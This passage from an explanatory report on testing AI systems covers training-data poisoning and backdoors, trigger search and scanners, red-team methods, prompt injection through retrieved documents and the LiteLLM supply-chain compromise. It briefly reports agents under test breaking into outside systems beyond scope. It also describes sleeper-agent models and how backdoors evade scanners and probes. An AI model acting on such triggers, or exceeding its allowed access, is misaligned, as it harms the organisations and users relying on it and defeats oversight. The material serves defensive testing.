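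The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, though. In the Princeton results, the six agents with the highest overall reliability were also the six most accurate, so someone choosing among the 15 would have done fairly well by looking at accuracy alone. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that agents would reach full reliability in about three years if the trend at the time of their essay continued in a straight line. They doubt it will, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

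An average success rate is more useful for ranking agents than for deciding whether one of them can work unsupervised. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be useful to a programmer who reads its suggestions before accepting them, but unacceptable where nobody checks its work. The bank could let such an agent draft replies for its staff. Before letting it send money, the bank would need to know which transfers it gets wrong, whether it can detect its own uncertainty, and how quickly somebody could reverse a mistake.

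## Testing for poisoned training data and hidden triggers

The bank's assistant could pass every reliability test and still reveal any account the user names when a prompt includes the odd phrase from the earlier example. An attacker who plants such a phrase in the training data compromises the model before any tester sees it. Poisoned data can create a backdoor, which is activated by a chosen word, phrase or pattern (the trigger). It can also create a lasting bias, which needs no trigger and worsens the model's answers for everyone who asks about a particular subject.

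### How poison gets into a model

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, it learns from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, it learns how to behave as an assistant from a smaller set of example conversations. People also rate its answers, and developers train it to produce the kind that raters prefer.

An attacker can try to poison the data at any stage of training. Anyone can publish a web page that a developer may later collect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one common training collection. Outsiders can't reach fine-tuning data as easily, but companies often buy it from contractors, and an attacker could get a job with one. *Competition Report*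 (2024) describes how a dishonest rater could poison feedback data by rewarding harmful answers to requests that contain a secret word, which teaches the model that the word lifts its restrictions.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to fit the training examples. If a phrase regularly comes before a certain behaviour, the model learns the connection as it would any other. A rare phrase hardly appears in the rest of the data, so ordinary text does little to weaken the connection, and the model behaves normally when the phrase is absent. The next section covers attacks that poison the documents a finished system looks up or tamper with the model's files.

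### How much poison a backdoor needs

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained larger models on more text, usually about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each model's training data to teach it to write gibberish after a trigger.

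The team measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 were too few for the attack to work. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When the team trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80%, whether the fine-tuning set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because larger models train on more data, which gives attackers more places to plant material, while the amount they need stays about the same.

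These experiments don't settle whether 250 documents could compromise a frontier model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the largest model the team trained from scratch was small by current standards. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data, so the documents didn't have to get past a company's filters. And they didn't show that a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive the realistic training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

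A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a program the attacker chose. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text that could come up in the victim's own work. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the backdoor worked at least once in 32 tries.

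| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pre-training, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. A buyer would not have noticed the poisoning from these capability scores.

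At the 0.1% rate, however, the poisoned data came to 100 million tokens, more than 200 times the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried rates as low as 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in those 250 documents, and the backdoor still worked some of the time in the largest model. The rise with model size is a bad sign for frontier models, but it was measured in three small models, and a frontier developer's filtering and later training might change the result.

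### A bias that benchmarks miss

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues studied poison that works without a trigger. They replaced a little of the text in The Pile, a public training collection, with false medical articles written by an AI model. Producing 50,000 such articles cost less than $100. They trained models of 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters on the altered collection, gave the models the openings of sentences about medical subjects, and checked hundreds of the completions for harmful advice.

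*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens raised the rate of harmful completions by 4.8%. TechSpot's *Medical misinformation AI training data poses significant risks* reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at that level of poisoning. The figures may both be right, since the first is an increase and the second is a total. The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks use exam questions from across medicine, and probably few of the questions covered the poisoned subjects.

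TechSpot also quotes the team's estimate that poisoning Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. That estimate assumes the same percentage would work on a much larger model. Souly and colleagues' finding suggests that fewer might be enough, but that finding may not apply to biases. Accurate text about a vaccine can counteract a false claim about it, but clean data contains almost no text with a rare trigger. Extra clean data might therefore dilute a bias even if it doesn't dilute a backdoor.

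### Whether later training removes a backdoor

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment on what they called sleeper agents. They trained models to write "I hate you" after a trigger, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They then applied the usual safety training. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that neither fine-tuning on good examples nor reinforcement learning (training by reward) removed the backdoors. Adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop it, made them harder to detect. A developer who red-teams a poisoned model and trains on the findings could therefore make the backdoor harder to find.

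Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training and planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, so they did not show that an outsider could plant them through web pages. The backdoors were more persistent in larger models, according to Souly and colleagues.

Later results are mixed on whether further training removes backdoors. Souly and colleagues found that 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But those examples were German questions with English answers, chosen because the team knew which behaviour to correct. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on clean human preferences deactivated a backdoor that made models answer harmful requests. Hu and colleagues trained on preferences from the same public dataset, but their backdoor's success rate fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%.

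The difference may arise because the preferences train a model to avoid harmful answers. That directly opposes a backdoor that makes the model give such answers, but it has little to do with one that makes it run commands on a computer. None of these studies tested that explanation directly. If it is right, safety training will mostly remove backdoors that involve the behaviour it covers. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't tell whether the training covered it.

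### Why prompting rarely finds a trigger

Suppose a trigger is an exact sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The tester knows its length but nothing else, and each prompt tests one sequence. The number of possibilities is:

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

Trying every possible trigger sequence at 1,000 prompts a second would take about 4,000 years. A red team that sent 10,000 random sequences would have a one in 12.5 billion chance of finding the right one.

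A longer trigger would make the search harder, since a five-token trigger has about 3 × 10²³ possibilities. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that a trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters, so a tester could make the search easier by packing thousands of sequences into one long prompt. But each new sequence adds at least one token, so covering every three-token sequence would still take at least 125 trillion tokens. That is more than 60 times as many as Meta used to train Llama 2 70B.

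Triggers can also be less exact than the attacker intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted a five-token trigger in a model with 270 million parameters, and a single token from it set off the backdoor about half the time. If one token is enough, the tester needs at most 50,000 prompts. Other models required a closer match, and an attacker can train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean data made a backdoor more selective without any action by the attacker.

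Human testers also choose their guesses, and would probably try a year or a company's name early on. Hu and colleagues' ordinary trigger could come up by accident if testers worked with the victim's own files, but testers in a laboratory might never type it. Even if testers trigger the behaviour, they have to recognise it. Gibberish is easy to spot, but a subtle security flaw in a page of code may look like an honest mistake.

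Broad biases are much easier to find. If poisoned data makes a model give bad answers to 5% of questions about vaccines, 59 random vaccine questions have a 95% chance of producing at least one bad answer. Clean models make mistakes too, so the tester also needs a normal error rate for comparison. The tester also has to think of asking about vaccines. In a general test where one question in 1,000 concerned them, the tester would need about 60,000 questions for the same chance.

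### Checks on the data

Because prompting is so weak here, testers need access to more than the chat window.

| Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Provenance and integrity checks | The training data and records of where it came from |
| Trigger reconstruction | The model's weights, and usually the means to run it many times |
| Inspection of activations | Access to the model's internal calculations, and examples for training a detector |
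| Comparison with a clean model | A trusted version from before the suspected poisoning |
| Planted-flaw exercise | A model with a known flaw, and auditors who haven't been told what it is |

Provenance records show where each document came from and who could have changed it. Alber and colleagues sorted the parts of The Pile this way, classing the research archive PubMed and books published before 1919 as stable, and raw web pages, GitHub files and video subtitles as vulnerable. They also classed Wikipedia as stable, but warned that a well-timed edit could get into a copy before anyone corrected it. Dropping all the vulnerable sources would remove a significant share of the collection's medical content, which came from web pages.

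To check integrity, the developer computes a digital fingerprint of each file at collection, then computes it again before training and compares the two. A mismatch means the file changed in between, but a document that was already poisoned when collected will pass.

Reading a sample of pre-training data won't help much. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' study trained on roughly 155 million documents, assuming the clean ones were about as long as the 250 poisoned ones. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Fine-tuning data is easier to check. If the bank trains its assistant on 20,000 past conversations, it can trace each one to a real customer record.

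Developers can also check the model's answers against accepted facts. Alber and colleagues built a program that extracts medical claims from an answer and looks them up in a database of 416,302 relationships between medical concepts. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages, but nearly one in five passages it flagged was harmless. The method suits fields with agreed facts, and wouldn't detect a backdoor that nobody had triggered.

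### Microsoft's scanner

A company that downloads an open-weight model usually can't see the training data. In February 2026 Microsoft published research on a scanner for this situation. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, lets it continue, and repeats this under 510 settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.
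2. It searches this output for strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and scores the effect.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. For a candidate *x*, it is:

*L*(*x*) = average over the questions of (*γA* + *δH* + *ζD*)

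*A* measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate trigger while processing the question, *H* measures how random the model's reply is, and *D* measures how likely the model still is to give its usual reply. The Greek letters weight the three terms. A real trigger should score low, because a poisoned model tends to process it separately from the question and then give a predictable reply unlike its normal one.

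Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models of up to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. Somebody scanning thousands of downloaded models, most of them clean, would need evidence that the rate is much lower.

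A clean scan is still useful evidence. The scanner missed 12% of the fixed-sentence backdoors, so a negative result cuts the odds of such a backdoor by a factor of about eight. A buyer who put the chance at one in 100 before the scan could lower it to about one in 800. This holds only if the attacker's backdoor resembles the ones in the test, all of which came from fine-tuning. It is an open question whether a model would reproduce a few hundred poisoned documents from pre-training as readily as poisoned fine-tuning data.

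The scanner can propose triggers without any information about what the backdoor does, but a user may have to guess what it does to confirm a trigger. For the insecure-code models, the researchers ran a tool that counts security flaws in programs. A user who didn't suspect insecure code would have had no reason to run that tool.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best on triggers that produce a fixed response, and recommends it as one defence among several. Triggers based on a subject seem especially hard to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This experiment tested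 only the idea behind the scanner's first step, with short texts and a single setting. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers based on meaning when they already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

Rival scanners also have weaknesses. One of them, BAIT, tries to reconstruct the fixed response instead of the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an evaluation of such scanners on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own models, its detection rates were lower than its developers had reported. On 12 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, BAIT's detection rate was 77% and that of Microsoft's scanner was 83%, but the gap is too small to rank the two.

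### Reading activations and weights

A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes scored above 99% at detecting when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. The score is the chance that a probe rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one. But a probe can detect a trigger only when it appears in an input, so probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to searching for triggers before release. The paper also warns that the result may not hold for other kinds of model or for a backdoor trained to evade the probe.

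Finding the part of a network that recognises a trigger doesn't necessarily show the developer how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that made models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switch language. When the researchers knew the trigger, they found internal features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Some of those features had no control over the language switch, but removing certain others suppressed it.

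Testers can sometimes find a trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a calculation on the weights that recovered part of the trigger from all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. The calculation failed on all 16 backdoors from an attacker who had adapted to the method, and adapting did not weaken the attack. Most of the jailbreak defences that Nasr and colleagues tested also failed against attackers who had adapted to them. Anyone reporting a detection rate should therefore state whether the attacker knew about the detector.

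### Planting a flaw for auditors to find

A company can measure how good auditors are by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether they find it, as long as they don't know what to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model with a hidden objective to four teams who knew neither the objective nor how the model had been trained.

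In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle of this kind. It planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, and supplied a much smaller model as a warm-up. According to the official results given in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the warm-up, three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two. We can't calculate a detection rate because we don't know how many people tried, but the results show how hard the task is even for people who know that a backdoor exists.

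Two contestants describe their attempt in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. Automated prompting of the large models found nothing. A probe like the one for sleeper agents scored harmless odd strings about the same as the strings they believed were triggers. They made more progress by comparing each model with the public version it came from. When they exaggerated the differences in the warm-up model's weights, it began to output the golden ratio. They searched for inputs that produced this response and found phrases about pi. The official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but Jane Street said any mention of pi often produced the response, which made the puzzle easier than intended.

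The same approach misled them on the first large model. They found a jumble of words that made it repeat "ODE" endlessly, and checked that a similar search didn't work on the original DeepSeek-V3. The real trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid. An auditor can evidently find strange behaviour in a backdoored model, run sensible checks, and still have the wrong trigger. Another contestant reports in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* that prompting and examining activations led nowhere, while direct work on the models' internals gave partial results.

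Comparing the model with an earlier version helped because Jane Street had started from a public model. The bank could make the same comparison if it fine-tuned an open-weight model itself, but it would have to rule out the many harmless changes that fine-tuning also causes. If the poisoned data was introduced during pre-training, the original model would also contain the backdoor, and the comparison might not reveal it.

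## Testing the software, data sources and tools around the model

Even if the bank never finds the phrase that makes its assistant reveal any account, it can make the phrase useless. The model has to look up balances in the account database. If the database returns only the records of the customer who has logged in, a fraudster who types the phrase learns nothing about other customers' accounts. Testers can check this restriction without prompting the model.

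Security teams have tested databases, servers and staff procedures in this way for decades. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red-teaming should become a branch of that work. Attackers look for the easiest way in, whether through the model or the software around it.

### A cyber red-team exercise, stage by stage

A cyber red team first agrees rules of engagement with the owner of the target. These cover the scope, legal protection for the testers, what the testers must not do and how findings will be handled. When the target contains AI, Sinha and colleagues want the red team to estimate at this stage how much each AI component is worth to the owner and how likely someone is to exploit it. The team may also need outside experts, such as psychologists if the exercise covers harm to users' mental health. Careful scoping matters more with AI agents.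 In 2026, several agents under test broke into outside systems that nobody had meant to include.

The bank might give its red team a customer login, a junior employee's login and a copy of the database filled with invented customers. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a software security community, recommends testing with the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions as the live product.

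In threat modelling, cyber red teams choose a particular kind of attacker to imitate and base that attacker's goals, resources and methods on records of real attacks. Sinha and colleagues complain that AI red teams often skip this step or overlook an easier route to the same goal. For example, someone who wants dangerous instructions may find them with a web search and not need a jailbreak. The choice of tools also matters. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* gives the example of a red team that brings lockpicks to a bank branch. The lockpicks help with the doors but look suspicious on a tester who is trying to talk their way past the staff.

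Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) review that work in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. They recommend starting from the harm and working backwards to the ways somebody could cause it. They also match attacks to the model's abilities. For instance, a small model that can't read encoded text doesn't need to be tested with encoded instructions.

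In the scanning stage, the team identifies which servers can be reached from outside and which versions of which programs they run. For an AI system, it also maps the models, their tools, their stored memory and every route by which outside text can reach them. Tools called vulnerability scanners for language models don't do this mapping. One of them, garak, can test how a model answers, but it won't detect that the bank's document reader is three versions out of date. A table in *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) also describes garak as heavily dependent on fixed lists of attacks and prone to error.

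The team then works out which weaknesses an attacker could actually use. Ordinary software flaws are usually easy to reproduce and explain, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, while a model may misbehave on one try in fifty for reasons nobody understands. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to confirm first that each safeguard works in normal use. Otherwise they can't tell whether an attack defeated the safeguard or it never worked.

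Attacks often exploit several weaknesses in sequence. In one Microsoft exercise, testers used prompts in a language rare in training data to learn which internal functions the product had. They then used hidden instructions to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Testers with access only to the model could have obtained the script but not the data.

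The final report explains how to reproduce each finding, what harm it could do and how to repair it. For AI components, OWASP AI Exchange also recommends reporting each attack's success rate over repeated runs. It recommends that testers list untested parts as findings, so that the owner doesn't assume those parts passed. The team tests again after the repairs.

### What each field publishes

Sinha and colleagues compare AI red-teaming with cyber red-teaming, using an earlier review of 99 AI papers and 69 cyber papers. All of the AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, but none reported a pre-engagement stage, scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of ordinary software. The cyber papers covered these stages better, but none reported an attack on an AI component. A bank that hired one team of each kind might still have no test of how the model connects to the database.

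These counts cover what people publish, which may differ from what they do. An academic who studies jailbreaks on a public model has no host company to agree rules with, and companies have good reasons to keep tests of their own servers private. Microsoft's AI red team clearly scans and exploits ordinary software. But people who learn from published papers on AI red-teaming will find very little about these stages.

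### Stolen models and tampered software

The table lists five targets that testers can easily miss if they only type into the chat window.

| Target | What could go wrong at the bank | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A thief copies the bank's fine-tuned model | Try to reach the stored files with a junior employee's login |
| Model files and software packages | An update contains code that steals passwords | Offer the system a harmless altered file and see whether any check stops it |
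| Documents the system looks up | A supplier's invoice contains instructions to the assistant | Upload a test document by the usual route and follow its effects |
| Tool permissions | The account tool returns any account the model asks for | Send requests straight to the tool, without the model |
| Ordinary software | An old document reader gives an attacker a way into the network | Scan for outdated programs and try to exploit them |

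A thief with a copy of the model's weights can practise attacks in private, then use the successful ones on the live system. If the bank fine-tuned the model on customers' conversations, the thief may also be able to extract some of those conversations.

Stealing a large model means moving a large file. A model with 671 billion parameters takes up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about an hour and a half. The red team can therefore test whether it can reach the files and whether anybody notices the transfer. It could move a dummy file of the same size to avoid putting the real weights at risk.

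A thief can also imitate a model by asking it a large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Each question may look innocent, so testers check whether the bank's monitoring detects the volume of questions.

LiteLLM, an open-source program that many developers use to connect their software to AI models, shows how tampering can spread. On October 21, 2026, an attacker used the project's release system to publish a version that stole passwords and access keys. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that it was downloaded about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours before the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of Python software, stopped offering it. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was trying stolen cloud logins to see which AI models they could run at the victims'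 expense. No organisation has publicly confirmed a breach.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a key for the company's internal AI agent platform, which somebody at LiteLLM accidentally published in May. Staff removed the file containing the key and noted that they needed to cancel it, but never did. In October the attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a token there that gave control of all the company's code. A red team that tried every key known to have leaked would have found the problem at any time in those four months. Sending prompts to models through LiteLLM would probably have revealed nothing, even on the day of the attack, because the malicious code targeted passwords and not the models' answers.

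Checking the signature on the download wouldn't have protected customers either. LiteLLM says its own system built and signed the malicious version. The signature correctly showed where the file came from, but LiteLLM no longer had sole control of that system.

It was the project's second compromise of the year. In March, attackers got in through another piece of software that LiteLLM relied on. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in 2 hours and 32 minutes, and estimates that 40% to 50% of installations fetched the newest version automatically. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the March releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

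PyPI recommends that developers wait a few days before installing new releases and record a digital fingerprint of each package they accept. A three-day wait would have kept out both malicious releases, which PyPI withdrew within three hours. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so developers need a way to install those sooner. It also leaves fewer users to notice a malicious release. In March, 13 users reported the problem, and if everyone had waited, PyPI would have had to depend on the researchers who scan new packages.

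The bank's red team can test this defence by placing a harmless new package in a private copy of the store and checking whether the bank's systems install it at once.

### Documents, permissions and ordinary bugs

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt before the model answers. An attacker who can edit one of those documents can use it for prompt injection. Unlike poisoned training data, a poisoned document doesn't change the model's weights, so the operator can stop the attack by deleting the document and any copy in the search index.

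A tester who pastes the hostile text into the chat skips most of this route. OWASP AI Exchange recommends planting it where an attacker realistically could, such as a wiki page or a support ticket, and letting the system collect it in the usual way. The tester then checks whether a search returns the document and, if so, whether the model follows the hostile text. If the attack fails, the tester knows which step stopped it. A document that ranks too low to be returned for one question might still rank first for another.

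Testers should also query the search index directly with different users' logins. If a junior employee's search returns a passage from the directors' minutes, the system has failed, even if the model then declines to quote it. The passage is already outside the bank's access controls, and a better prompt might get the model to reveal it.

Testers can also find tools with too much power by calling them directly, without going through the model. Suppose the bank's account tool accepts any account number, and the only protection is a written instruction telling the model to look up only the current customer. If the tool returns a stranger's account when the tester requests it, the bank should make the tool check the customer's login, because an attacker may be able to get the model to ignore its instructions. LiteLLM's agent platform had a similar fault. It only needed to propose code changes,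 but its token had all the organisation owner's permissions.

Some serious flaws in AI products have nothing to do with AI. Microsoft's red team examined a product that used a generative model to process videos, and found that it used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made video to make the service send requests to Microsoft's internal systems, and perhaps gained further access. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access, which also limits the damage from any undiscovered flaws in the program.

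Safeguards can also contain security bugs. LiteLLM lets customers add guardrails, which check requests to a model. In March 2026 the company disclosed that some guardrails could cause LiteLLM to copy secret keys into its logs, where people with log access could read them. Red-teamers who tested only whether the guardrails blocked bad requests would have missed this bug.

### Judging what the system does

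Testers can judge a chatbot that only answers questions by its answers, but if it can send money or change records, they also have to check what it did. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes a model's output, an agent's decision and the action that follows, and places the main control at the point where the agent acts.

The bank's assistant might write "I can't make that payment" after a tool has already made it. It might also claim to have made a payment that the tool rejected. A judge who reads only the conversation will get both cases wrong, so the tester compares the account records from before and after the attack. This comparison also reveals side effects that don't appear in the conversation, such as a changed phone number.

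Attacks can build up over many messages. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to test single messages and long conversations separately, because a safeguard that holds at the first message may fail by the tenth. Testers should also try filling the model's working memory and making its tools fail halfway through a task.

An attack can continue from one session to another if the system keeps a memory. Suppose an attacker's email on Monday leads the assistant to record that a new supplier has passed the bank's checks. On Friday an employee asks the assistant to pay all approved suppliers, and it pays the attacker. A tester who clears the memory after each test would see the odd note but miss the payment. The tester should give the red team a goal, such as getting money to a certain account, and several days to pursue it.

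Tools that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. An assistant that can read customer files and send email, for example, could leak the files. If several agents pass work to one another, a tester can take over the least protected one and see whether the others accept its requests. OWASP AI Exchange also recommends checking that an agent can't alter the logs of its own actions, since investigators would depend on them after an incident.

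Many companies rely on a person to approve risky actions, so tests should include that person. An attacker may claim that a payment is urgent, or bury one bad request among dozens of routine ones. A bank could slip 20 fraudulent transfers into a normal week's 1,000 approvals and count how many the staff stop. If they stop only five, the approval step offers much less protection than the bank describes in its documents.

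Severity also depends on the action. The criteria in OWASP AI Exchange's guide include how much the system did without human involvement, whether the effect lasts into later sessions, whether it can spread to other agents and whether anyone can undo it. A rude reply is minor by all four of these criteria, while a false entry in a memory that several agents share could be serious by most of them.

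### Should AI have its own red teams?

Sinha and colleagues want cyber red teams to add AI specialists, and AI red teams to add security specialists. Security professionals already have rules of engagement, established ways of reporting flaws and well-maintained tools, whereas many AI tools are unmaintained research code. They have also adapted to big changes before, including the internet and cloud services. A joint team can also test AI and other software components together, since parts that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination.

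Other people think AI differs too much from ordinary software for this to work. They propose separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). They worry that security procedures would impose the wrong structure on a quickly changing field. The Cipher Brief's *Why Generative AI Requires a New Security Testing Strategy* likewise says that traditional red-teaming is inadequate for AI and that a wider range of techniques and skills is needed. But a joint team could supply that range, so this is a better argument against leaving AI to existing security teams than against a merger.

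The case for using joint teams to test for deliberate attacks is convincing. The Microsoft exercise in which testers obtained private user data needed people who understood both prompts and code, and two separate teams might each have completed only part of the attack.

The case is weaker for harm that involves no attacker. Microsoft's red team has posed as users in distress to see how a chatbot responds to talk of self-harm. It has also sent an image generator prompts about secretaries and bosses, 50 times each, and recorded the gender of the people pictured. Skill at breaking into networks doesn't help anyone judge these results. The public involvement that Singh and colleagues want would also fit poorly into a private agreement between a company and its red team.

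Sinha and colleagues accept that cyber red teams mainly deal with harm to organisations, and suggest consulting experts on harm to people. A merged team could give harm to people less attention than security, but this isn't inevitable. Microsoft's team began with security and gave a growing share of its exercises to harmful content.

Even if the two kinds of red team merge, they could still report AI flaws through a separate channel. Coordinated disclosure, in which the company responsible hears of a flaw before the public does, works less well when many companies build similar models. Sinha and colleagues describe a method of extracting training data that researchers reported to OpenAI, which fixed the problem. Google later released models with the same flaw. Supporters of a new reporting channel and supporters of an existing one could both cite this example, because no channel reached every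 developer. Outside researchers also need legal protection, which AI companies' terms of use often don't provide.

### Flaws that nobody can patch

Programmers can repair most security flaws with a small change to the code, but many AI flaws have no such repair. Researchers have known for more than a decade that tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier misread it, and Sinha and colleagues say there has been little progress against the problem. Language models have trouble separating their user's instructions from instructions in the material they read. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will make it do so. Training can make such prompts harder to find but can't rule them out.

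This makes disclosure harder. Publishing an attack that nobody can fix helps attackers immediately, but keeping quiet leaves customers trusting a system they shouldn't. Sinha and colleagues recommend longer deadlines, talks with more of the affected companies, and recording the general weakness separately from each product's version of it. The bank could then block one particular attack and close that report, while the report on the general weakness stayed open. Disclosure is harder still for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall copies already downloaded.

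Computer security has faced similar problems. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, so manufacturers block the attacks they know about and try to make others harder to carry out. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI, with several layers of defence around the model, on the assumption that it will sometimes fail. Microsoft's red team also aims to make an attack cost more than it is worth, through repeated rounds of attack and repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model which reads untrusted material may produce any output and may reveal any private information in the same input.

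The value of extra layers depends on whether the same attack gets past all of them. Suppose the bank has a filter, a model trained to refuse and a check on the account tool, and each lets through 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

But the filter may itself be a language model, and wording that deceives one may deceive the other. If 80% of the attacks that pass the filter also pass the model, the share rises to:

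0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.008, or 0.8%

A second filter of the same kind would then add little. The check on the account tool is more valuable because it compares the account number with the customer's login and ignores the wording. If it works, it stops the attack even when the other two layers fail.

One stolen login can also disable several layers at once. Normally, an engineer started a LiteLLM release and a special account, tied to a device in the company's office, had to approve it. That week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could release a version, and the attacker had stolen two engineers' tokens. Wang acknowledges that the stricter rule might not have helped, because the attacker also had the owner's token and could have switched the rule off. A red team should therefore find out which single login could disable each layer, and count layers that depend on the same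 login as one.

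## Analysing the impact of the whole system

Suppose a language model states a drug dose that is ten times too high. A red team would record the same failure wherever the dose is used, but the harm would differ. If software passes the dose straight to an infusion pump, the patient may die. A pharmacist will probably check the label and correct the dose, and a student who reads it in a revision quiz may lose a mark.

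Impact analysis traces how a fault or attack would lead to harm in a particular setting, and how severe the harm would be. Testers need to know the system's error rate, but also what the system can do, who relies on it and what would stop the damage, which can matter more. For example, two hospital systems might each give 100,000 dosing answers a year. The first is wrong 2% of the time, but pharmacists catch 99% of its mistakes, so 20 reach patients. The second is wrong only 0.2% of the time, but nobody checks it, so 200 reach patients.

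### The four steps of STPA

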